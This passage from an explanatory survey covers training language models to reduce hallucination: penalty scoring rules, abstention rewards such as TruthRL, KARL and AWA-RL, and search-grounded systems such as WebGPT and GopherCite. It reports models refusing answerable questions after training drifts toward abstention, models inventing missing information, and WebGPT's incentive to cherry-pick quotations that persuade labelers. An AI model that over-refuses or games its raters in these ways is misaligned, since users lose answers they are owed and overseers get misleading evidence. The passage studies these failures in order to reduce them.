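which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. At $t = 0.75$ the formula gives 3, although the 2025 paper prints 2, apparently by mistake. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

The same reasoning gives a break-even confidence for any set of rewards. If a right answer gets a reward of $r$, a wrong one $w$ and an abstention $a$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence $p$ satisfies $p > (a-w)/(r-w)$.

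| Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Small reward for refusing | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience's overall score | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Kang and colleagues' RL experiment | 2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| Confidence target of 75% | 1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| Confidence target of 90% | 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |

Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, penalise wrong answers in this way, and candidates know the rule in advance. Kalai and colleagues want the same for language models. If the penalty is unstated, models that answer less often do best when it is large but lose to models that guess more when it is small, so no model is best overall unless it is always right. If the penalty is stated, one model can adjust its answers to suit each penalty. Testers can then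 check whether it answers less often, and more accurately, as the confidence target rises.

### Fewer errors on SimpleQA, but no more right answers

SimpleQA, a set of very hard factual questions used in some of the recall experiments above, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Kalai and colleagues used it to compare two small OpenAI reasoning models in the company's post accompanying the 2025 paper. The last column below shows the models' scores per 100 questions, recalculated with a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer.

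| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Score at a 50% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-thinking-mini. The latter seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. It was right on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini. If it had had o4-mini's knowledge and abstained at random, it would have got only about 12% of all questions right.

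Even so, its score is below zero, and a model could score higher by always saying "I don't know". The two models also differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison doesn't show which change in training reduced the errors.

In 2024, *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more questions than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise what it doesn't know. The later o4-mini also reasons before answering but declined only 1% of the questions, so reasoning evidently isn't enough on its own to make a model decline when it should.

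### Preferring the more factual answer

Early factuality training gave no explicit reward for abstaining. Tian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models towards more truthful answers, using either SFT or DPO and judging each answer as a whole. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, argue that this is too coarse, since one answer can mix true and false claims. Their method, reinforcement learning for hallucination (RLFH), scores each claim separately:

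1. The model answers a question, then splits its own answer into short factual claims.
2. It compares each claim with passages retrieved from Wikipedia and labels it correct, wrong, vague, or one of two hedged versions, for claims stated with uncertainty.
3. It rates how informative each claim is, from 1 to 5.
4. Correct claims earn a reward and false or unverifiable ones incur a penalty, with the size depending on how informative the claim is. A separate reward for informative sentences discourages the model from refusing or giving very short answers.

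Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 general-knowledge questions from HotpotQA and compared the result with their own runs of Tian's method. The table shows results on the biography test, which was outside RLFH's training data.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Requests answered | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 17.6 | 12.5 | 84% | 48.7 |
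| Tian's method with DPO | 18.1 | 12.3 | 85% | 50.6 |
| Tian's method with SFT | 5.7 | 4.0 | 99% | 54.1 |
| RLFH | 17.3 | 11.0 | 79% | 55.8 |

The SFT version improved its score by writing about a third as much. On biographies, RLFH mainly taught the model to leave out false claims, which fell by 12% with little change in the number of true ones. On HotpotQA, the source of its training questions, the model also learned to state more true facts. True claims rose from 4.6 to 6.2 per answer, and false ones fell from 2.4 to 2.1.

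The researchers don't split their results by how well known the subjects are, and they removed prompts that lacked a Wikipedia page. The penalty for unverifiable claims could also be a problem for rare facts. If a model correctly recalled the schoolteacher's birthday from her obituary, a checker limited to Wikipedia would penalise that date much as it would an invented one.

In reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF), Xu and colleagues (2024) sampled a model's answers to find out what it knew, then built preferences among right answers, abstentions and errors. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran the method using DPO and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer wrong answers on general and biomedical questions, but also fewer right ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions, its error rate rose from 18.0% to 39.9%. The training questions weren't multiple-choice,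 and what the model had learned about abstaining apparently didn't carry over to the new format.

### Questions that nobody could answer

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song and colleagues, 2025) documented a side effect of rewarding correct answers. When a problem lacked necessary information, models trained with RL tended to invent it and answer confidently. Song and colleagues built a set of unanswerable math problems that researchers can add to training.

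*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) used these problems to train a 3-billion-parameter model. One example asks for the value of $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. On an unanswerable question, the model receives a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying the missing information. The paper reports that the trained model abstains much better than the original and still performs strongly on answerable questions.

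But an unanswerable question is different from one whose answer the model doesn't know. The schoolteacher's birthday has an answer, and on answerable questions this reward gives the model 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". Training on obscure birthdays as answerable questions would therefore teach the model to guess. Success on undefined variables is weak evidence about rare facts, and the tests don't cover rare facts separately.

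### A small reward for refusing

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded refusal on ordinary factual questions too. A correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering has the higher expected reward when the model is more than 10% confident. Answers in the wrong format lost 0.2. The training set combined TriviaQA questions with math problems, a quarter of which were deliberately unanswerable.

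The researchers tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, on new TriviaQA questions and on SimpleQA. These results are for the version that also checked a summary of the model's reasoning.

| Model and test | Right before | Right after | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 33.7% | 45.4% | 65.9% | 28.9% |
| MiMo-7B, TriviaQA | 36.5% | 45.9% | 61.5% | 27.9% |
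| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA | 2.7% | 1.8% | 70.6% | 13.0% |
| MiMo-7B, SimpleQA | 1.9% | 2.2% | 51.1% | 14.2% |

On SimpleQA, errors fell by about three quarters or more, but the share of right answers hardly changed. This is roughly what we'd expect if feedback can teach a model to abstain on facts it hasn't stored but can't supply those facts. On TriviaQA, the models also gave more right answers. Since answers had to match the reference exactly, some of that gain may come from learning the expected form, as Ma and Hewitt found.

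The two tests differ in more than the rarity of their facts. TriviaQA supplied training questions and SimpleQA didn't, so we can't tell from the study whether accuracy failed to improve because the facts were obscure or because the questions were unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues don't break down either test by how often the facts appear in pretraining text.

During training, MiMo-7B learned to refuse much faster than it learned to recall. Its error rate on TriviaQA fell sharply in the first 40 steps, while its accuracy rose only slightly. Most of the gain in accuracy came after the error rate had levelled off.

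### How a fixed three-way reward leads to silence

TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a stronger rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Gao and colleagues compared TruthRL with a binary reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and with their own method, KARL. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 19,200 Natural Questions items and also tested it on BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark not used in training.

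| Training | Natural Questions: right | Wrong | Abstained | BioASQ: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| RLKF | 28.7% | 40.6% | 30.7% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 27.6% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed three-way reward (TruthRL) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

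The binary reward produced the most correct answers and eliminated abstention, as expected from Kalai's argument. Llama 3.1 had seldom abstained before training, so its error rate still fell. Qwen2.5 7B had abstained on 32.5% of Natural Questions items before training. The binary reward raised its accuracy from 23.0% to 37.0%, but also raised its error rate from 44.5% to 63.0%.

The fixed three-way reward cut errors sharply but also cost right answers on both tests. In some runs, the model soon abstained on every question. To explain this, Gao and colleagues looked at how the RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns rewards into training signals. As in Ma and Hewitt's experiment, it compares the reward for each sampled answer $i$ with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage:

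$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The full formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model responds to a question eight times, with seven wrong answers (−1 each) and one abstention (0). The mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.125/0.33, or about −0.38, and the abstention gets 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65. Training therefore strongly reinforces the single "I don't know".

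If the question asks for the schoolteacher's birthday and the model never learned the date, pushing it toward abstention is right. But the model can easily produce the same group, with no right answers, when it has stored the fact but seldom recalls it. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, about 66% of groups of eight contain no right answer. Training then makes abstention more likely, so fewer attempts can produce the right answer and be rewarded. Training on binary rewards might instead have made the fact easier to recall.

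Gao and colleagues looked at groups of answers to the same question and found that, among those that affect abstention early in training, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions. These groups push the model towards abstaining, and because it uses the same parameters for all questions, the effect can spread to questions it could have answered. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the model learns nothing more from that question.

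### KARL's conditional reward

KARL bases the reward for abstaining on whether any of the eight answers is right. If at least one is right, right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. The table shows the resulting advantages for two groups.

| Eight answers | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
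| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | none | 0 | 0 |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | Fixed three-way | none | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | KARL | none | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| 1 right, 6 wrong, 1 abstention | Binary | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 right, 6 wrong, 1 abstention | Fixed three-way | +2.33 | −0.54 | +0.90 |
| 1 right, 6 wrong, 1 abstention | KARL | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

With one right answer in the group, the fixed reward still encourages abstention, while KARL's conditional reward discourages it. With no right answer, the two rewards give identical advantages, so the conditional reward alone doesn't stop the early drift. KARL therefore trains in two stages. The first uses the binary reward on half the questions and the conditional reward on the rest, so the model gets better at recalling facts without losing the ability to abstain. The second uses the conditional reward throughout,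 to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

Both stages mattered. When the researchers used only the conditional reward, accuracy on Natural Questions fell to 36.0%. When they used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because it produced no abstentions for the second stage to reward.

KARL gave more right answers than the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. On Natural Questions, its accuracy was 7.8 points higher and its error rate 5.2 points higher. Under the scoring rules above, KARL scores better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right one, which means a confidence target below 60%. A lawyer who wanted 90% confidence would be better off with the fixed reward.

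On BioASQ, errors fell from 43.9% to 9.5% while accuracy rose slightly, which is encouraging for topics the training didn't cover. For Qwen2.5, errors fell from 35.0% to 21.8% and accuracy stayed at about 43%. But Gao and colleagues don't split any of their tests by rarity. A biomedical fact may appear in many papers, so BioASQ isn't a test of facts that appear only once.

The choice of training questions could limit how well the method works for rare facts. When Gao and colleagues trained only on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5% of test questions and was wrong on 51.0%. Training on questions that the original model got right about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as the standard mixture. A developer whose questions are mostly about famous people would therefore teach a model very little about when to abstain.

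Lucky guesses can also look like knowledge. Eight random guesses at a birthday have only about a 2% chance of including the right date. But if an appeal ruling must have favoured either the landlord or the tenant, eight random guesses have a 99.6% chance of including the right answer. KARL would then treat the ruling as something the model can recall, and penalise the model for saying "I don't know" even if it had only been guessing.

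### When the model stops answering altogether

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse the drift mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. They consider rules that give 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. They represent the choice between answering and abstaining with a number $v$, which training adjusts. The model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function.

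If answering everything would lose points on average, training lowers $v$. The model could in principle keep answering the questions it gets right, but when questions share parameters, points lost on the ones it gets wrong can also lower $v$ for the ones it gets right. The KL penalty should pull $v$ back towards its starting value.

However, the same factor, $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, multiplies both forces on $v$. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. So both the incentive to answer known questions and the pull of the KL penalty weaken as the model answers less often. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer who watches only the average reward would think training was going well.

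Che and colleagues also find that dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the effect of the chosen penalty. If seven of eight samples abstain and one answers, a right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% confident, whatever target the developer intended, such as Kalai's 90%.

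In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty rule led the model, within ten training steps, to stop answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered, as the theory allows. The proofs rely on simplifying assumptions, and Che and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest result doesn't cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer and what to say. The collapse isn't inevitable, since TruthRL's final model in the comparison above still answered almost half of the Natural Questions items. Che and colleagues' experiments concern questions the model can solve, with no separate results for rare facts.

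### Rewarding an honest confidence score

Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and state a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Besides a reward for correctness, it gets a Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts:

$$1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 20% chance of being right, the average score is 0.84 for a stated confidence of 20%, but only 0.35 for a stated confidence of 90%. An honest report always gives the highest average. Damani and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed a reward of this kind in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

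After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold and hides answers whose stated confidence falls below it. A hospital could use a threshold of 90% and a quiz app 30%, with the same model. For the schoolteacher's birthday, the model would guess a date and give a confidence near zero, and the user would see only "I don't know". Che and colleagues report that this training simultaneously raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

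Leng and colleagues' remedies for overconfidence used human preferences as a substitute for correctness, whereas the Brier score needs checked answers, so it can't score confidence on questions without known answers. It could still help with such questions if the model learns to match its confidence to how familiar a name is. But calibration is an average, so a model can be well calibrated over all questions while being overconfident about obscure people. Checking for this would require comparing stated confidence with accuracy separately for rare facts, which Che and colleagues don't do.

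### Long answers need credit for what they include

A single choice between answering and abstaining doesn't suit a biography, because the model may have learned the subject's profession but not her birthday. In the 2025 study, Wang and colleagues gave a long answer full credit for factual accuracy only if the checker found support for every claim in it, and made smaller deductions for bad formatting and lack of detail. After training, Qwen3-4B's biographies averaged 8.0 claims, down from 16.6, and the share of true claims rose from 28.7% to 75.7%. The average biography went from about 5 true claims and 12 false ones to about 6 true and 2 false. MiMo-7B improved less, with false claims falling from about 16 to 8 and true ones from about 4 to 3. Human evaluators found that the trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of the biography requests and MiMo about 20%.

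The same team's next study, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tried to stop models from avoiding errors by saying less. For each training question, language models wrote a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Covering all the required points earns a coverage score of 0.8, and optional points can then raise it to 1. The full reward is

$$0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R$$

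where $G$ is 1 if every sentence has support and 0 otherwise, $C$ is the coverage score, and $R$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the original model. The table gives averages over four tests.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
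| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| Rubric only | 14.9% | 52.8% | 34.5 |
| Combined | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

The combined reward improved support and coverage for both models. The trained models also did better than the originals on creative writing and on following checklists, which were outside the training data. However, neither task tests knowledge of factual topics the data didn't cover.

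However, $G$ falls to 0 after one unsupported sentence, so further false sentences don't reduce the reward through that term, and some may increase coverage. A reward that counts false claims, as RLFH's does, would keep penalising them.

Biographies written without reference documents hardly improved, and the share with no unsupported sentences stayed near zero under every reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to what the original models knew about the people, which this training didn't address. In the 2025 study, 44% of Qwen3-4B's trained biographies passed a similar test, but that test counted a refusal as correct. The 2026 training instead gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short for the checker to judge, probably including a plain "I don't know".

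## Search as a source for facts the model has not stored

Training in abstention can at best teach a model to say it doesn't know the schoolteacher's birthday. With a search tool, the model could find her obituary, if the newspaper has put it online, and copy the date. This turns an open-domain question into a closed-domain one, because the model can answer from the page without having stored the date. It would still have to write a good query, choose the right page and read it accurately.

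Search can greatly increase accuracy. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA's questions correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger GPT-5-thinking reaches 95.1% with web search. That is close to the ceiling, since about 3% of the benchmark's own answers are probably wrong. But SimpleQA is well suited to search because each question has one short, undisputed answer.

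Search also helps the rater, who can check a claim about a little-cited appeal ruling against a quoted passage without having to find the ruling. Two early systems used human feedback in this way.

### Human feedback on answers with quotations

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser with commands to search Bing, follow links, scroll and quote. The model collected quotations as it browsed, then wrote an answer from them. It first learned by imitating about 6,000 human browsing sessions. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

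Labelers then compared pairs of answers, each shown with its quotations. The full procedure was to rate how trustworthy the sources were, mark how well they supported each claim, and choose the more useful answer overall. Labelers didn't have to do their own research, which the researchers thought would be difficult and subjective. A comparison still took about ten minutes, and two labelers agreed 73% of the time. The reward model learned only from the final choices, about 16,000 of them. Ties counted as a 50% chance of each answer being preferred.

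The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A separate group, who saw the answers without citations, preferred them to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less than choosing among 64 answers, and combining the two added little. WebGPT is therefore good evidence for using human feedback on sourced answers, but weaker evidence for the RL step of RLHF.

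Nakano and colleagues didn't directly measure how often WebGPT hallucinated, because labelers found subtle hallucinations hard to spot. They report that its remaining errors were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that used a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The model read pages from Google Search and supported each answer with one quotation. The software forced the quotation to match the page word for word, so the model couldn't invent it. Raters judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They then picked the better of two answers.

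The reward model was trained on about 33,000 such pairs to predict which answer raters would prefer and whether they would find an answer both plausible and supported. Like the raters, it was given only the quotation, not the whole page. The table shows how often raters found answers plausible and supported.

| Method | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
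| RL, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Best of many answers, chosen by the reward model | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| The same, declining about 30% of questions | over 90% of attempts | over 80% of attempts |

The reference answers for Natural Questions, with their Wikipedia passages, scored 83.5% on the same test. Each test had only about 120 questions, so these figures are uncertain by 6 or 7 points.

GopherCite replaced an answer with "I don't know" if its score from the reward model fell below a fixed threshold. Answering all of 100 Natural Questions items gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. Answering only 70 gives about 63 good and 7 bad, so the system avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones. Answering 70 of 100 ELI5 questions avoids 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones. The reward model was a better guide to which questions to decline than the language model's own probabilities.

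These results provide little evidence about rare facts. Menick and colleagues kept only Natural Questions items with an answer in Wikipedia, and only ELI5 questions whose top Reddit answer included a link. Almost every question therefore had a suitable page to find.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

HalluHard is a harder test. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, research and medicine and 200 in programming. A second language model plays the user, asking two follow-up questions. The tested model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and an AI judge then looks up those sources, reading the full text where it can.

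In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims with a wrong reference or a source that doesn't support them. In programming, it is the share of responses that contain an invented package or function, or a similar error. The rate differs from both AA-Omniscience's measure and the definition used here, because an unsupported claim may still be true.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
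|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, with most of the improvement in research and medicine. But with search, Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law. Both models now have successors, and Fan and colleagues found that more capable models generally hallucinated less, so current rates may be lower.

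For research questions, the paper separates bad references from unsupported content:

| Model | Reference wrong | Content unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models usually cited a real paper with the right details. But at least 22% of Opus 4.5's claims, and at least 45% of GPT-5.2's, came with a correct reference to a source that didn't support them. A reader who checks only that the paper exists would miss these errors.

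Fan and colleagues think paper titles appear across the web, while the details often appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, and Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic sources, which probably explains some of the difference between them. This is discouraging for niche topics, since an obscure finding is less likely to have an encyclopedia article summarising it.

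The judge makes mistakes too. On more than 120 claims about research, its judgements matched those of human annotators 97.0% of the time for references but only 87.9% for content. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content judgements. These errors are far too small to explain the gap between 84% and 30%, but small differences between models are not reliable.

### Other reasons niche topics are hard to search

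Sometimes search has no document to find. A search tool limited to Wikipedia would find no article for about half the names in *WildHallucinations*, and searching the whole web won't help if the schoolteacher's obituary exists only on paper.

A model may also fail to search when it should. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about real but obscure artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and give wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess. A model that decides for itself when to search might skip the search for the same reason.

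Shared names can mislead a search even when the right page exists. In a 2026 study of search agents, one question was what happened to the "Curonians" in the region where Erich Zakowski was born. The agent found a passage explaining that people often confuse an extinct Baltic tribe with a later fishing people because several languages use the same word for both. It chose the later group and answered correctly. Two schoolteachers with the same name are a harder case, because neither woman's obituary is likely to mention the other. A model that found the wrong obituary could give a false birthday with a real citation, and a rater who saw only the quotation might approve it.

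Weak sources are another problem. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that a true answer would have been hard to support, because there may be no page stating that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. Likewise, the only page available on a niche topic may be wrong.

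WebGPT did better on the same benchmark, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their instruction to prefer reliable sources. WebGPT still sometimes relied on unreliable sources, as when it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues also warn that their training encourages a model to cherry-pick quotations that labelers will find convincing. A labeler who knows nothing about the subject can check that a quotation supports a claim, but can't tell whether the model left out better evidence against it.

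### Training a search agent to admit that it found nothing

A search agent, which can run several searches before it answers, also needs a reward for abstaining, or it will tend to guess when the evidence is missing. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, propose abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "not enough information" earns an amount that depends on the question:

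$$r_{\text{abstain}} = 1 - p^{\gamma} - P$$

Here $p$ is the estimated chance that an ordinary search agent, trained without abstention, gets this question right, with a minimum of 5%. The "courage" factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, lowers the reward for giving up. This matters because giving up takes much less work than another search. $P$ adjusts for the agent's recent behaviour. It cuts the reward when the agent has been abstaining more than expected and raises it when the agent has been abstaining less. Leaving $P$ aside, the rewards for abstaining are:

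| Chance of a right answer ($p$) | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Since a wrong answer earns 0, the agent should answer when its confidence exceeds the reward for abstaining. Suppose its confidence before searching, $p$, is 20% and the reward for abstaining, $\gamma$, is 0.2. If the search turns up a clear passage and the agent becomes 90% confident, it should answer. If the search finds nothing and its confidence drops to 5%, it should abstain. A separate reward encourages the agent to cite passages that contain every step needed for the answer.

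The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had first imitated a stronger model's searches. They tested it on three sets of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The table gives averages, and the figures for wrong answers are calculated from the other two columns.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
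| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 1$ | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

With $\gamma$ at 0.2, AWA-RL cut errors by more than a third and lost 2.3 points of accuracy. A fixed reward of 0.2 led to about the same number of errors, but accuracy was 4 points lower than with AWA-RL. Without the initial imitation, even a fixed reward of 0.05 made the agent abstain on 99.9% of questions, while AWA-RL still got 45.9% right.

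Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the three sets, but stayed at about 39% on MuSiQue, where the untreated agent got most questions wrong. Errors on MuSiQue fell from 60.5% to 46.8%.

In one published example, the agent declined to answer when its searches failed. The question was how many miles of highway there are in the city where China's Yongle Emperor greeted the addressee of an edict. After several searches, the agent settled on Nanjing and found a passage giving the density of highways there, but not their total length. It considered deriving a total of 210 miles from the density, but noticed that the passage didn't support this and replied "not enough information".

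Zhang and colleagues present this as a well-justified abstention, and it was, given the evidence the agent had. But the question has an answer, 140 miles. Some of the Wikipedia text the agent retrieved has gaps where distances should be, so the search tool may have dropped the figure.

AWA-RL rewards factuality using an AI judge and reference answers, so it doesn't show what human raters would teach a search agent. The researchers also removed training questions that the agent had failed on every attempt, and many of these probably had no useful page to find. Their main worry is about underrepresented cultures and languages. Models already do worse on these topics, so the reward for abstaining will be higher, and the agent may too often tell people who ask about them that there isn't enough information.
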